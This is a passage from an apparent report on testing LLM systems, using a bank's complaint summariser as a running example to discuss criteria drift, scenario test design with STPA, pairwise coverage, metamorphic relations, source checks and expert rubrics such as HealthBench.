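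In the final version, the researchers set a separate task of finding offensive pages that the model had missed. Workers earned one cent for every five pages they submitted, plus a bonus that depended on how confident the model had been in its wrong answer. They earned up to 50 cents for a page the model got wrong with near-total confidence, and proportionally less for an error at 75% confidence.

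For the adult-content model, more than 25% of the pages that players submitted exposed an error, compared with 16% of the pages in a sample the researchers had people check. For hate speech, the figures were 27% and 9%. The researchers drew the sample at random but took equal numbers of pages from each band of the model's confidence. This normally finds more errors than plain random sampling, so the players did better than a fairly strong baseline. However, the percentages leave out pages that players looked at and decided not to submit, so they don't show which method takes less work per error found.

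The players also found worse errors. In a quarter of them, the model was 100% confident that an offensive page was harmless, whereas most errors in the comparison sample were near misses. When the researchers trained new models on some of the players' cases, those models did well on the rest, which suggests that the players had found systematic blind spots. The same models did poorly on errors from the comparison sample, so each method found errors that the other missed.

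Later researchers changed how people or software search for failures. Lakkaraju and colleagues' 2016 algorithm chose which cases to label. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* (2019) describes a method in which workers see a simple rule that approximates the model's confident predictions and are challenged to find a case that contradicts the rule. In 2021 Google invited the public to search a large collection of photographs for ones that models label confidently but wrongly, according to Android Police's *machine learning faces its toughest challenge yet discerning doughnuts from bagels* (2021). Lee and Kahng cite a newer contest, Adversarial Nibbler, which recruited people from diverse communities to expose faults in image generators.

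The bank can't copy the payment rule exactly, because an omission has no confidence score. Attenberg and colleagues also assumed that nobody would dispute the right answer once they knew it, but people do dispute what many summaries should say. The bank could instead pay handlers for each summary that would have led them to a wrong decision, if a colleague agrees. It could pay more for greater harm or for a new type of fault. If it paid the same for every fault, handlers would probably submit wrong dates, just as the early players submitted harmless pages.

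### How standards change during the reading

People who read many outputs often change their minds about what counts as a fault. Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*. They observed it in nine practitioners, recruited through Twitter, who had built products on language models. Each participant received 100 outputs in which a model had extracted up to three well-known names from a tweet and described each in a sentence. Participants had up to 40 minutes to produce a set of automatic pass-or-fail checks while thinking aloud. They used a tool called EvalGen, which suggested criteria for them to edit, had them mark outputs good or bad, and then kept the version of each check that agreed best with their marks.

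Participants needed criteria to mark the outputs, but they worked out those criteria as they marked. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them at first failed any output containing a name that wasn't a proper noun, then decided to pass outputs if most of the names were proper nouns. One participant twice marked an output bad only to be consistent with earlier marks. Another, who had asked for suggested criteria before marking anything, said afterwards that the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

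Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully determine the criteria before people judge outputs. That is a strong claim to base on nine people who had 40 minutes for an unfamiliar task. Perhaps their criteria changed because they were still learning the task, and would have settled within a few hours. Shankar and colleagues reply that participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs they saw, so new outputs would change the criteria again, but they did not run longer sessions to test this. Husain gives the example of Phillip Carter of Honeycomb, who was judging his own product. While reviewing the database queries that Honeycomb's AI assistant wrote, Carter realised that he had been judging certain edge cases inconsistently.

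At the bank, a reader's criteria could drift for the better, as when she realizes that a summary should mention any bereavement, or for the worse, as when she starts to accept a wrong date because so many summaries contain one. The bank can't distinguish these changes if it keeps only the latest criteria, so it should record each change with the reason and the summary that prompted it.

Drift also distorts the counts. If readers add the bereavement criterion at summary 300, they judged the first 299 without it, so a failure marked "seen once" may also have occurred in those earlier summaries. Readers need to reread some of them.

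Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, measured how much people's verdicts change over a longer period. They asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate seven research ideas on two occasions, typically about three weeks apart. One idea, written by a human, appeared both times, and participants were not told to expect the repeat. Their two ratings of its overall quality agreed moderately, with an intraclass correlation of 0.59, where 1 would mean identical ratings. Agreement on its clarity was lower, at 0.28 on a similar scale.

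There is only weak evidence for the movement in one direction that the word "drifts" in the title suggests. The average rating rose by 0.44 points out of 10, which could be chance, and the weight participants gave to qualities such as originality did not change detectably. This looks more like inconsistency than a change in standards. Inconsistency can still mislead a tester. Zhang and colleagues tuned a system to the first round of ratings, and its apparent improvement in the second round disappeared once they adjusted for the change in ratings of the repeated idea.

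The bank could also repeat items by mixing 30 old summaries into each new batch without telling the readers which ones are old. It could then check whether a drop in reported faults comes from a better tool or from more lenient readers.

Lee and Kahng's system deals with changing standards by letting the test set and the model's instructions grow together. When a user marks an output wrong, the system prompts them for a reason, generates three similar inputs for them to mark, suggests a new instruction, and reruns every saved case. In the experiment with 16 students, participants also judged 20 real comments that had not been used to write the instructions. The model's agreement with their judgements averaged 0.69 when they had used the full system and 0.56 when they had used the simpler version, where 1 is perfect agreement. Twelve participants strongly agreed that the full system had clarified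 their own policy, compared with six for the simpler version.

Ten minutes is too short to show what happens when the saved verdicts become outdated. If the bank decides in March that summaries may omit a death from several years ago, then reverses that policy in September, its test set will still pass summaries that omit those deaths until someone changes the March verdicts.

### What reading by hand misses

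Even careful readers can miss rare faults. If a failure affects one summary in 10,000, it harms about four customers a year, and a random sample of 500 summaries has only a 5% chance of including an affected one. An exploratory session can find such a fault if somebody thinks of the situation that triggers it.

A reader can find other faults only by checking the original file. If the scanner skipped the page of the letter that mentioned the husband's death, the trace will not mention the death either, and the summary will match the trace. Even reading the letter is not enough if the customer mentioned the death only in a phone call that nobody transcribed.

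Some harms appear only when someone compares many outputs. Suppose the summariser tends to call women "upset" and men "dissatisfied", and handlers take upset customers less seriously. Either word may be fair in any single case, so someone reading the files one at a time would see nothing to record. Or suppose the tool leaves out the remedy for 2% of customers who write in a second language and 1% of everyone else. If 50 of the 500 customers write in a second language, the readers should expect one omission in that group and four or five among the other 450. They would record them all as the same type of failure, with no reason to suspect that omissions are twice as common in one group. To find out, the bank would have to decide which groups to compare and count across thousands of summaries.

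## How are scenario test cases designed?

A *scenario test case* consists of an input, the conditions for running it and the criteria for an acceptable output. It lets a team create the situation it wants to test and run the same test again whenever the system changes. A bank, for example, can test how its system handles a bereavement without waiting for one to appear in a random sample of files.

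### The parts of a test case

The overdraft complaint could give the bank this test case for the complaints summariser:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Situation | A customer disputes an overdraft charge and mentions a recent death in passing |
| Input | "You took £38.40 in overdraft interest on 14 March. You say you warned me in your notice of 20 February. My husband had died the week before and I wasn't opening the post. I have now checked my statements, and I was overdrawn for six days, not nine. Please refund the £38.40 and confirm this in writing." |
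| Conditions | Typed letter with no attachments; current model and prompt; five separate runs, all of which must pass |
| Must appear | The amount and date of the charge; the dispute over six or nine days; the refund she wants; her husband's death shortly before the notice |
| Must not appear | Anything the letter doesn't support, such as a claim that she ignored the notice |
| Severity | High, because a handler who doesn't know about the death will send the standard reply |
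| Author and reason | A complaints handler wrote it after a real summary left out a bereavement |

The criteria specify facts but leave the wording and order open, so a summary can pass whether it is chronological or starts with the refund. They also record policy decisions. If the bank decides that a summary may leave out a death from four years ago, it can write a test case that allows this, so reviewers don't have to argue about it every time.

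The severity rating keeps an average score from hiding a serious omission. AI Verify Foundation's report on the Singapore pilot gives the example of summarizing a colonoscopy report. A standard quality score may give every key claim equal weight, but a summary that leaves out the number of polyps may be worthless. The last row of the table helps whoever inherits the test decide whether the bank still needs it.

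This test case also needs a paired case that uses the same letter without the sentence about the husband. If the model fails the original case and the developers respond by telling it to report every death, the paired case will show whether it has started to invent deaths.

### Working back from harm

Someone still has to think of the situation to test. One way is *hazard analysis*, in which engineers start with the harm they want to prevent and work back to its possible causes. One influential method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson and Thomas explain in *STPA Handbook* (2018) with examples from aircraft, spacecraft and power plants.

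STPA covers accidents in which every part worked as its designers intended. In one handbook example, a rental company in Washington State fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The motion of a ferry triggered the devices, and the ferries stood idle until tow trucks removed the cars. Similarly, the widow can get a reply to her complaint that ignores her husband's death even when every sentence in the summary is true and the handler follows the procedure.

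For the complaints summariser, an STPA might run as follows:

1. **Losses.** The team lists what the people affected could lose. One loss is that a bereaved customer suffers avoidable distress or expense.
2. **Hazards.** A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss in the worst conditions. Here, it is that the bank decides a complaint without knowing about a vulnerability the customer has disclosed. "The summariser omits a death" would not qualify, because it names one component and one cause, and analysts who start there can easily overlook other causes.
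3. **Unsafe control actions.** The team draws a diagram of who directs what and what information comes back. It then takes each action and asks when it would be dangerous to do it, to leave it undone, to do it at the wrong time, or to stop it too soon or continue too long. Sending the standard reply is unsafe if the customer has disclosed a death.
4. **Constraints.** The team turns each danger into a requirement. The handler must know about any disclosed vulnerability before sending a decision.
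5. **Tests.** The team works out how the requirement could fail and writes a test for each way. The summary might omit the death, or the scanner might skip the page. The summary might mention the death in its last line, after the handler has stopped reading. The customer might mention it in a second letter that arrives after the tool has written the summary.

The last-line test requires the bank to watch handlers at work, so the bank can't run it on the model alone. *Exploring the Impact of Large Language Models on Safety-Critical Processes* (2025), which applies STPA to language models, likewise traces risks to both the tool's behaviour and how people work with it.

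*Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems*, a talk by Schulker (2024), analyzes a tool that answers questions about military planning orders, which can exceed 100 pages. The loss to be prevented is a planning decision based on faulty information. The analysis lists 17 unsafe control actions, and only four concern the language model's own responses. Others include a search component failing to fetch relevant records and a person not checking the answer. Schulker compared the list with existing measures for language models and found that some were irrelevant to the losses. He also found nothing in the research literature to help measure risks to information security.

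Schulker's list covers model responses that are false, late, missing or confidential, but not responses that are true but incomplete, which would also matter to the bank.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses a language model to write safety analyses. The hazards it identifies include three that a tester could miss by reading only finished reports: an unlogged call to the model, a report emailed before its errors are resolved, and a tampered system description that steers the analysis.

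The method takes a lot of work. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) describes a small system with five components and 20 control actions. If each action can be unsafe in four ways, the team must consider 80 unsafe control actions, and if each of those has four kinds of cause, there are 320 loss scenarios. This workload may be one reason why, according to *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), people who build products with machine learning seldom try to anticipate hazards.

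Charnetzki and Pomales (2025), in *Hazard Analysis for RAG-LLM Systems*, provide six general scenarios for teams to adapt. They work at MITRE, a US research organisation, and developed their approach for the Department of Defense. They prepared the scenarios because they found that even experts struggled to write a reasonably complete set of hazards from a "blank page". In "unacceptable quality output goes undetected", for example, the team has to ask how users will judge whether an output is good enough. At the bank, this would lead the team to consider handlers who see only the summary. Charnetzki and Pomales demonstrate the method on a fictional system and report no test results.

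### Combining listed conditions

Hazard analysis may tell the bank to test for missing bereavements, but the result could depend on where the customer mentions the death or how she words it. The team can list such conditions as dimensions and combine their values:

| Dimension | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| What the customer discloses | Bereavement, serious illness, job loss, relationship breakdown, caring for a relative | 5 |
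| Where the disclosure comes | Opening, middle, end, a later message | 4 |
| Subject of the complaint | Overdraft, card payment, mortgage, loan, account closure, branch service | 6 |
| Format | Typed, scanned handwriting, phone transcript | 3 |
| Wording | Plain statement, euphemism, implied by another detail | 3 |

This grid gives 5 × 4 × 6 × 3 × 3 = 1,080 combinations. Checking one run of each would take 180 hours at ten minutes per summary.

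*Pairwise coverage* needs far fewer cases. The team chooses them so that every pair of values from two different dimensions appears in at least one case. The grid contains 173 such pairs, and each case covers ten of them. The two largest dimensions, subject and disclosure, form 6 × 5 = 30 pairs. Each case can contain only one of these 30, so the team needs at least 30 cases. For this grid, 30 well-chosen cases are also enough, and checking one summary for each would take five hours.

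Pairwise coverage guarantees that any two listed values appear together in at least one test. If the tool always drops a death mentioned in the middle of a file, whatever the subject, format or wording, at least one of the 30 cases will trigger the failure. The tests will also trigger any failure that depends on a single value, such as ignoring every later message.

Pairwise coverage includes every combination of two values, but it doesn't guarantee every combination of three. For example, the tool might omit a death only when the customer mentions it in the middle and uses a euphemism. Disclosure, position and wording have 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 combinations, and 30 cases can include at most half of them. Covering every combination of three values would take at least 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 cases. Pairwise coverage comes from conventional software testing, where a fault often depends on only one or two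 settings. A language model's output can change with almost any detail of the input, so the bank has less reason to test only pairs.

A case can also include the right pair and still miss the failure. If the tool leaves out the death in half of its runs, a single run will miss the problem half the time, and five runs will miss it about 3% of the time. The failure may also depend on something outside the grid, such as whether the widow wrote the letter herself or her daughter wrote it for her. As with exploratory sessions, the results don't show how often the tool fails in real use.

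Testers can also vary real inputs. In the Singapore pilot, the testing firm Resaro took 100 ordinary queries to an anti-money-laundering assistant and altered them, for instance by adding numerical or logical errors. The bank could take a real complaint, remove the personal details and move the sentence about the death from the first paragraph to the fourth.

### Starting from past incidents

The bank can also base test cases on incidents elsewhere. To turn the FCA's case of the debt firm that ignored a cancer diagnosis into a test, the bank would only need to write a similar letter and require the summary to report the diagnosis and the lower income.

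A test case that closely copies an incident mostly tests whether the same thing would happen again. To learn more from the incident, the team has to ask why it happened. Leveson and Thomas describe a counterpart to STPA for this, Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory (CAST), in which investigators identify the factors behind an accident. Walsh and Schulker (2025) apply CAST to AI in *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems*.

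For the overdraft complaint, investigators would ask why the handler never opened the original letter. One answer is that the summary looked complete. This suggests tests for any important fact that a summary could omit and still look complete, such as an earlier complaint about the same charge or a request to communicate only in writing. Once the tool is live, the bank can derive tests from its own incidents in the same way.

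### Known and unknown scenarios

Carmakers also have to test for situations that they haven't thought of. The international standard ISO 21448, *Road vehicles: Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), deals with vehicles that cause harm without any part breaking down. For example, low sun might dazzle a working camera so that it misses a pedestrian. The standard sorts scenarios by whether the engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Applied to the summariser, the four groups might look like this:

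| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A short typed complaint that the tool has summarised well in tests | A faint scan that the team knows the tool misreads |
| **Unknown** | A situation that nobody has considered, but which the tool handles well | A death mentioned in passing, before anyone at the bank noticed the problem |

Engineers reduce the known hazardous scenarios by redesigning the vehicle or restricting its use. They search for unknown ones with simulations and road tests, and can then work on any they find. They have to show that the remaining risk is acceptably low, but not that they have found every hazard.

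The bank can adopt the same aim and keep a similar record, but it will have more trouble telling which scenarios are hazardous. A collision in a road test is hard to miss, but a summary that leaves out a death can pass every check on the team's list. The team would then record bereavement letters as known and not hazardous. The standard uses "unknown" to describe situations, but when testing a summariser, an unknown unknown can be an unanticipated type of failure in a familiar situation.

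Safeer Mohiuddin, co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI, also draws on self-driving cars in a guest article for AI Verify Foundation's report. He matches fixed datasets to known cases, simulation to known unknowns and edge cases, and red-teaming to "adversarial unknowns". A widow's honest letter isn't adversarial, so under this scheme the bank would find the problem only if somebody thought of her letter as an edge case.

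Mohiuddin also underestimates the number of tests needed to find rare failures. He writes that catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time with 99.99% confidence takes about 10,000 prompts. If the prompts are independent, 10,000 give only a 63% chance of seeing the failure at least once. Reaching 99.99% takes about 92,000.

### Scenario testing in practice

Guardrails AI also tested AskMax, the chatbot that answers travellers' questions at Singapore's Changi Airport. It wrote user personas with help from the airport's business staff, then used people and a language model to generate large numbers of prompts to suit each persona. According to AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025), the firm ran about 100 conversations on each topic, drawing on the airport's knowledge base. Automatic judges checked the replies for hallucinations, toxic language and needless refusals.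 The firm revised the judges three or four times to match criteria discussed with the airport, and its reviewers then checked a sample of the judges' decisions.

A second firm, PRISM Eval, tested for deliberate misuse by sending about 27,000 adversarial prompts in six categories, including hate, illegal activities and social engineering.

The case study reports that the participants changed their priorities partway through because the simulated conversations revealed recurring patterns. In Guardrails AI's *Testing Changi Airport's Chatbot* (2025), an airport manager says the simulation helped identify "previously overlooked or under tested cases". That page also advertises the simulation product, and neither account describes the overlooked cases or gives the number of failures found. The cases may have involved new types of failure, or just more hallucinations on untested topics.

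The test's design also limited which faults it could find. The judges looked for three kinds of fault, so any other kind would be found only if a reviewer happened to notice it. The firm also used the same knowledge base to generate the conversations and to check the answers for hallucinations. If the knowledge base gave the wrong terminal for an airline, a chatbot that repeated the mistake would probably pass.

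Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, proposes a fuller plan, aimed mainly at healthcare and clinical research. The framework has six categories of risk, each with its own tests:

| Risk | Main tests |
|---|---|
| Factual errors and omissions | Questions with reference answers or lists of required facts |
| Harmful or out-of-scope advice | Requests that the system should refuse or redirect |
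| Privacy and security | Invented personal details planted in the data, and hidden instructions in documents |
| Bias | Pairs of inputs that differ only in a characteristic such as gender |
| Instability after changes | A fixed set of tests, repeated after each change |
| Adversarial misuse | Attempts to break the system, with successful ones saved as tests |

Zhou defines an omission as leaving out a critical fact that a competent domain expert would consider necessary for the task. The missing bereavement fits that definition, but an expert would still have to list the death as a required fact. The bank could use paired inputs to check whether the tool calls women "upset" and men "dissatisfied", changing only "Mrs" to "Mr" in a set of letters and comparing the summaries.

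Zhou acknowledges that nobody has evaluated the framework across several organisations or uses. According to the abstract, the paper includes a case study of an assistant in a clinical research platform, but that section is missing. Other parts give examples of possible failures, but not the number of failures that the tests found. The framework and the Changi case study can therefore help a bank plan its tests, but they don't show how well those tests work.

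### Can scenarios reach what their authors didn't imagine?

The main objection to scenario testing is that a suite contains only the cases its writers could imagine. If nobody on the team thinks of bereavement, the suite won't include the overdraft letter. MITRE's experts had trouble starting from a blank page, and Schulker's list does not include omissions. Both facts support the objection.

Defenders of the method can reply that test writers don't have to imagine the whole failure. In hazard analysis, they start from the harm, and there are far fewer kinds of harm than ways to cause it. Leveson and Thomas suggest keeping the list of hazards to about seven to ten. A team that starts with "the bank ignores something the customer disclosed" will soon ask what customers disclose, and can find bereavement in the FCA's table of vulnerable circumstances.

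The bank can also ask people outside the team to write scenarios. Developers may think of faint scans and long attachments, while a complaints handler will remember customers who didn't mention the important fact until the fourth paragraph. Staff at a bereavement charity would know other ways people mention a death.

Finally, a grid includes combinations of ordinary values that few people would think to write down. In one of the 1,080 cases, a customer complains about a closed account and implies, in a later phone call, that he looks after his mother.

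These replies are convincing for situations the team hasn't listed, but less so for types of failure it hasn't listed, because the grid supplies inputs and people still have to write the criteria. If the tool wrongly describes the man in the phone call as his mother's legal representative, the summary will still pass a test that checks only whether it mentions his caring role. The team should therefore have someone read at least some of the scenario outputs in full, with the original file and without a checklist. This is feasible with 30 cases.

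There is little evidence on how much hazard analysis helps a team find failures it would not otherwise have imagined. Leveson and Thomas claim that STPA can identify "unknown unknowns" early in development. They report that in every comparison it found all the causes that older methods found, and many more. In some cases, only STPA found the cause of a real accident that the analysts had not been told about. If that is right, it answers much of the objection. But Leveson created the method, their handbook refers readers to workshop presentations for details, and the comparisons predate today's language models.

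A better test would have two teams write scenarios for the same summariser, one by brainstorming and the other with STPA and a grid. After a year of use, researchers could count how many of the failures that had occurred each suite would have caught. None of the studies of language models described here made this comparison.

### How test suites age

A test suite can become outdated when the model's supplier releases a new version, customers start to complain about a new product, or the bank changes its policy on what a summary should include. Zhou recommends a *frozen regression suite*, a small, fixed set of important cases and past failures. The team reruns it whenever the model, the prompt or the source documents change, and checks whether each output still meets the criteria, since the exact wording will vary.

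A frozen suite shows whether old problems have returned, but it won't include new kinds of complaint. Zhou also warns that fixed collections of adversarial prompts go stale as models and usage change. The bank therefore needs to add new cases too. It should report results for old and new cases separately, because a fall in the combined pass rate could mean either that the tool got worse or that the tests got harder.

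Another problem with suites is *overfitting*, in which developers adjust a system to pass particular tests without improving it much on other inputs. Suppose the summariser fails the overdraft test and a developer adds an instruction to the prompt: "If the customer's husband has died, say so." The test now passes, but the tool may still leave out the death of a mother or miss the meaning of "since I lost John".

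The bank can detect this by hiding some cases from the developers. Suppose that after three months of adjustments the tool passes 98% of the cases the developers can see, but only 80% of a hidden set from the same grid. Unless the hidden cases are harder, or the set is small enough for chance to explain the difference, the visible score is inflated. Once developers study a hidden case to fix a failure, it is no longer hidden and someone has to replace it. Replacements are easy to find because the first 30 cases leave 1,050 of the grid's combinations unused. But these replacements still share the grid's dimensions, so the bank also needs some hidden cases from people who have never seen the grid.

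## How can an output be judged without a reference answer?

A test case lists what a summary must contain, but the bank still has to check whether each summary contains it. People can do this by reading for 30 cases, but not for many thousands. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) gives rough costs from earlier studies for assessing 1,000 outputs: $1,000 or more with people, $10 to $50 with an LLM judge, and about a cent with a program that looks for exact matches. The cheaper methods are all partial oracles, so the bank needs to know which errors each one can detect.

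### Rules and properties

A rule check is a short program that tests for a property every acceptable output should have. To write one, a team breaks a vague requirement into specific properties. For a chatbot that answers from a knowledge base, Commey breaks "accurate" into three: the retrieved documents support every factual claim, dates and numbers match the source, and the chatbot declines to answer when the sources are insufficient. A simple program can compare dates and numbers, but checking the other two properties usually takes some judgement.

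For the complaints summariser, one rule might be that every sum of money in the summary must appear in the file. The program finds each sum, converts it to a standard format and searches the file for it. If the summary gives the overdraft charge as £34.80 instead of £38.40, the program finds no match and the summary fails.

An empty summary would pass this rule, because it contains no wrong amounts. The rule measures *precision*, the share of the stated items that are right. *Recall* is the share of the required items that the output includes. To measure it, the bank has to list what each summary should contain. In the Singapore pilot, the metrics for the anti-money-laundering assistant covered both. According to AI Verify Foundation's report, they measured whether its text contained the right amounts, dates, names and critical instructions.

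The rule also misses a correct figure in the wrong place. "The bank charged £38.40 on 20 February" passes a check on amounts and dates, although 20 February is the date of the notice. The rule raises a false alarm if the file lists two charges of £19.20 and the summary correctly gives the total, because £38.40 doesn't appear in the file. And it can't detect the missing death, which involves no amount. The bank could require a mention of bereavement whenever the letter contains "died" or "funeral", but somebody has to think of bereavement first, and the rule would still miss "since I lost John".

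Rule checks are quick enough to rerun after every change. Commey tested two small open models on 30 cases for each of three tasks, using several versions of the prompt. Adding generic rules to the user's prompt was meant to improve results, but one model then passed only 9 of the 30 cases on using and citing sources, down from 26. The bank could catch a drop like that within minutes of editing its prompt.

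### Metamorphic relations

Sometimes a tester doesn't know the right answer for any single input but does know how the answers for two inputs should be related. The sine function is the usual example. For every angle x in radians, sin(π − x) = sin x. A tester who doesn't know the sine of 1.234 can use a program to compute the sines of both 1.234 and π − 1.234, then compare the answers. If they are 0.9438 and 0.9338, at least one is wrong, though the tester can't tell which.

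This is a *metamorphic relation*. In general form, if two inputs stand in a relation Rᵢ, the outputs must stand in a relation Rₒ:

Rᵢ(x₁, x₂) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), f(x₂))

A program can satisfy the relation and still be wrong. If it returned double the correct sine for every angle, it would pass every test of this kind, because both answers would be wrong by the same factor.

For the complaints summariser, the team could use relations such as these:

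| Change to the file | What should happen to the summary | Failure it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Put the documents in a different order | The facts stay the same | The tool leaves out details from later documents |
| Change only the customer's name | The tone stays the same | The tool calls one customer "upset" and another "dissatisfied" |
| Add an unrelated leaflet | The facts stay the same | Terms from the leaflet appear in the summary |
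| Change £38.40 to £52.10 throughout | The amount changes and nothing else does | The tool takes the amount from the wrong place |

The relation about document order could expose the missing bereavement even if nobody had anticipated it. Suppose the widow's letter is the last of four documents and the summary omits the death. The tester moves the letter to the front, and the new summary mentions the death. The two summaries contain different facts, so the test fails and somebody investigates. But if the tool omits the death wherever the letter is placed, the summaries match and the test passes.

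The team has to choose changes that should not alter the facts. Reordering whole documents is fairly safe, but reordering sentences within the overdraft letter could change when the husband appears to have died. The letter says he died "the week before", meaning the week before the notice, and that phrase could end up after a different date.

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, measured how well the method works on language models. They reviewed 1,024 papers and collected 191 metamorphic relations for 24 language tasks, including 17 relations for summarisation. They implemented 36 relations and ran about 561,000 tests on three models, including a 2023 version of GPT-4. The tests covered question answering, sentiment, logical inference and relationships between named things, but not summarisation.

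On average, the models violated a relation in 18% of tests, and the rate for individual relations ranged from 0% to 80%. The researchers checked a sample of violations by hand (their paper gives its size as both 937 and 967) and judged 62% to be real faults and 38% false alarms. The false-alarm rate ranged from 0% to 70% depending on the relation and the task, according to *LLMORPH* (2026), a paper on the testing software. The most common cause of false alarms was that the software had changed the input too much or too little. In one case, it was supposed to add a spelling mistake to "What is the capital of Chile?" and turned "capital" into "apitpul". Other false alarms occurred because the program that compared the outputs didn't recognise two answers as equivalent.

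At these average rates, 1,000 pairs of complaint files would produce about 180 alarms, nearly 70 of them false. A reader who spent ten minutes on each would need 30 hours to sort them. Long summaries might well produce more false alarms than the short answers in the study, because there are more ways to word them.

Cho and colleagues also had labelled answers for the original inputs, so they could see what the relations missed. In about 27% of all tests, the original answer was wrong but the relation held. In another 10%, the answer was wrong and the relation failed. A single test therefore missed almost three-quarters of the wrong answers, usually because the model made a similar mistake on the altered input. In 11% of tests, the original answer was right but the relation failed, often because the altered input had exposed a fault that couldn't be found by checking the original answer against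 its label.

Even when a violation is real, the team may not know what to repair. In ordinary software, developers can trace a failed test to a particular piece of code, but *From Untestable to Testable* points out that with an AI model, the cause may lie in its billions of parameters. A bank that buys access to a model can't change those parameters, so it can only refine the prompt, filter the outputs or add other safeguards around the model.

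### Agreement between runs and models

Testers can also run the same file several times without changing it. If the summaries contain different facts, at least one has left something out or added something. In the Singapore pilot, the testers of Standard Chartered's email tool compared drafts it had written from the same inputs. They used *cosine similarity*, which converts each text into a list of numbers and measures how closely the lists align. This score may be too coarse for the bank's summaries, because two that differ only in a clause about a death could score as almost identical. Comparing the facts one by one would take longer but expose the difference.

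Suppose the summariser omits the husband's death in half of its runs on the overdraft file. In about 94% of sets of five runs, some summaries will mention the death and others won't. Comparing them will reveal this difference even if nobody listed bereavement as something to check. If the summariser omits the death in every run, the comparison won't reveal the omission.

Using different models helps if they make different mistakes. If two models each omit the death in 10% of such files, and their errors are independent, both will omit it in only 1%. But their errors are unlikely to be independent. Both models receive the same prompt, and an instruction to concentrate on the disputed charge may lead both to omit the death. If the scanner skipped the page, no model can report what was on it.

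Agreement between judges is still somewhat informative. *FinResearchBench II* (2026) compares three finance experts with a panel of three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on 4,052 judgements about financial reports. The panel's majority verdict matched the experts' on 90% of the items. That makes the panel useful for screening, although its verdict differed from the experts' on the other 10%.

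### Checks against the source

A source check measures groundedness by comparing each statement in the summary with the file. The result depends on whether the file has to support a statement or merely not contradict it, as these examples from the overdraft complaint show:

| Statement in the summary | What the letter contains | Must be supported | Must not be contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank charged her £38.40 on 14 March | The same facts | Pass | Pass |
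| She has complained before | Nothing about this | Fail | Pass |
| She says she was overdrawn for nine days | "Six days, not nine" | Fail | Fail |

The stricter test suits the bank better, because an invented earlier complaint could change how a handler treats the customer. It also needs a more careful checker, because a program that searches for matching phrases would reject the word "widow", which the letter supports but never uses. In the pilot, the testers of Standard Chartered's emails reported both a hallucination rate and a contradiction rate, so a reader could tell inventions from direct conflicts.

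A source check assumes that the file is correct. If the customer miscounted and was actually overdrawn for nine days, her letter still supports the statement "she was overdrawn for six days". The summary should attribute the claim to her, but a checker that ignores attribution won't detect when it is missing. A source check also doesn't detect omissions from the summary.

The bank can run the comparison the other way and list every statement in the file that the summary leaves out. The list will include the husband's death even if nobody has thought of bereavement. But the list will be long. If a file contains 60 statements and a good summary reports 15, the check will list 45 omissions, nearly all harmless, and someone has to pick out the ones that matter.

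### Expert-written rubrics

With a rubric, domain experts make that choice in advance. They write down what a good answer should contain, give each criterion a weight and subtract points for specific errors. Suppose the bank's rubric for the overdraft complaint gives 8 points for the amount and date of the charge, 5 for the dispute over six or nine days, 7 for the refund and 9 for the husband's death. A summary that includes everything except the death scores 20 out of 29, or 0.69. If the experts forget to include the death in the rubric, the same summary scores 20 out of 20.

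OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) applies this method to medical questions. It contains 5,000 conversations between a user and an AI system and 48,562 criteria, nearly ten per conversation. Physicians wrote criteria specific to each case. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) describes the scoring. Each criterion carries positive or negative points and belongs to one of five categories: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality or instruction following. An automatic grader checks which criteria a response meets, adds up their points and divides the sum by the maximum positive total.

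To check the grader, HealthBench's developers had physicians judge whether responses met 34 shared criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that agreement between physicians ranged from 55% to 75%, and that agreement between physicians and the grader fell in the same range. The paper also analyses 60,896 judgements and finds that physicians split on 22.5% of cases.

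Raw agreement can be misleadingly high because some of it happens by chance. The physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, and two people who each marked 77% as met at random would agree about 65% of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. If every case is treated as if two physicians had judged it, kappa is roughly 0.36, which is modest for experts applying written criteria.

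Borgohain and Mariathas looked for the cause of the disagreement and found that differences between lenient and strict physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the case. Missing context or ambiguous wording in a conversation more than doubled the odds that physicians would disagree, while genuine medical uncertainty made no detectable difference. This suggests the bank should give its reviewers the whole file, although missing context explained only about 3% of the disagreement.

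Later benchmarks use similar rubrics for other professions. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 finance and legal professionals wrote 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria, with weights from −10 to +10. A second expert reviewed each task and rubric. Independent experts then marked criteria as valid or invalid, with 93.9% agreement. But when two experts used the criteria to grade answers, their kappa was only 0.589. Hisada and colleagues found a similar gap when they adapted 79 HealthBench cases for Japan. Both reviewing physicians approved 93.6% of the criteria without changes, but they agreed only 75.6% of the time on whether an answer met them.

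The high approval rates don't show that the rubrics are complete. PRBench's instructions call for criteria that cover every aspect of a perfect answer, but an expert who marks each existing criterion as valid or invalid isn't asked what is missing. To look for gaps, the bank could have a second handler write her own list before seeing the first.

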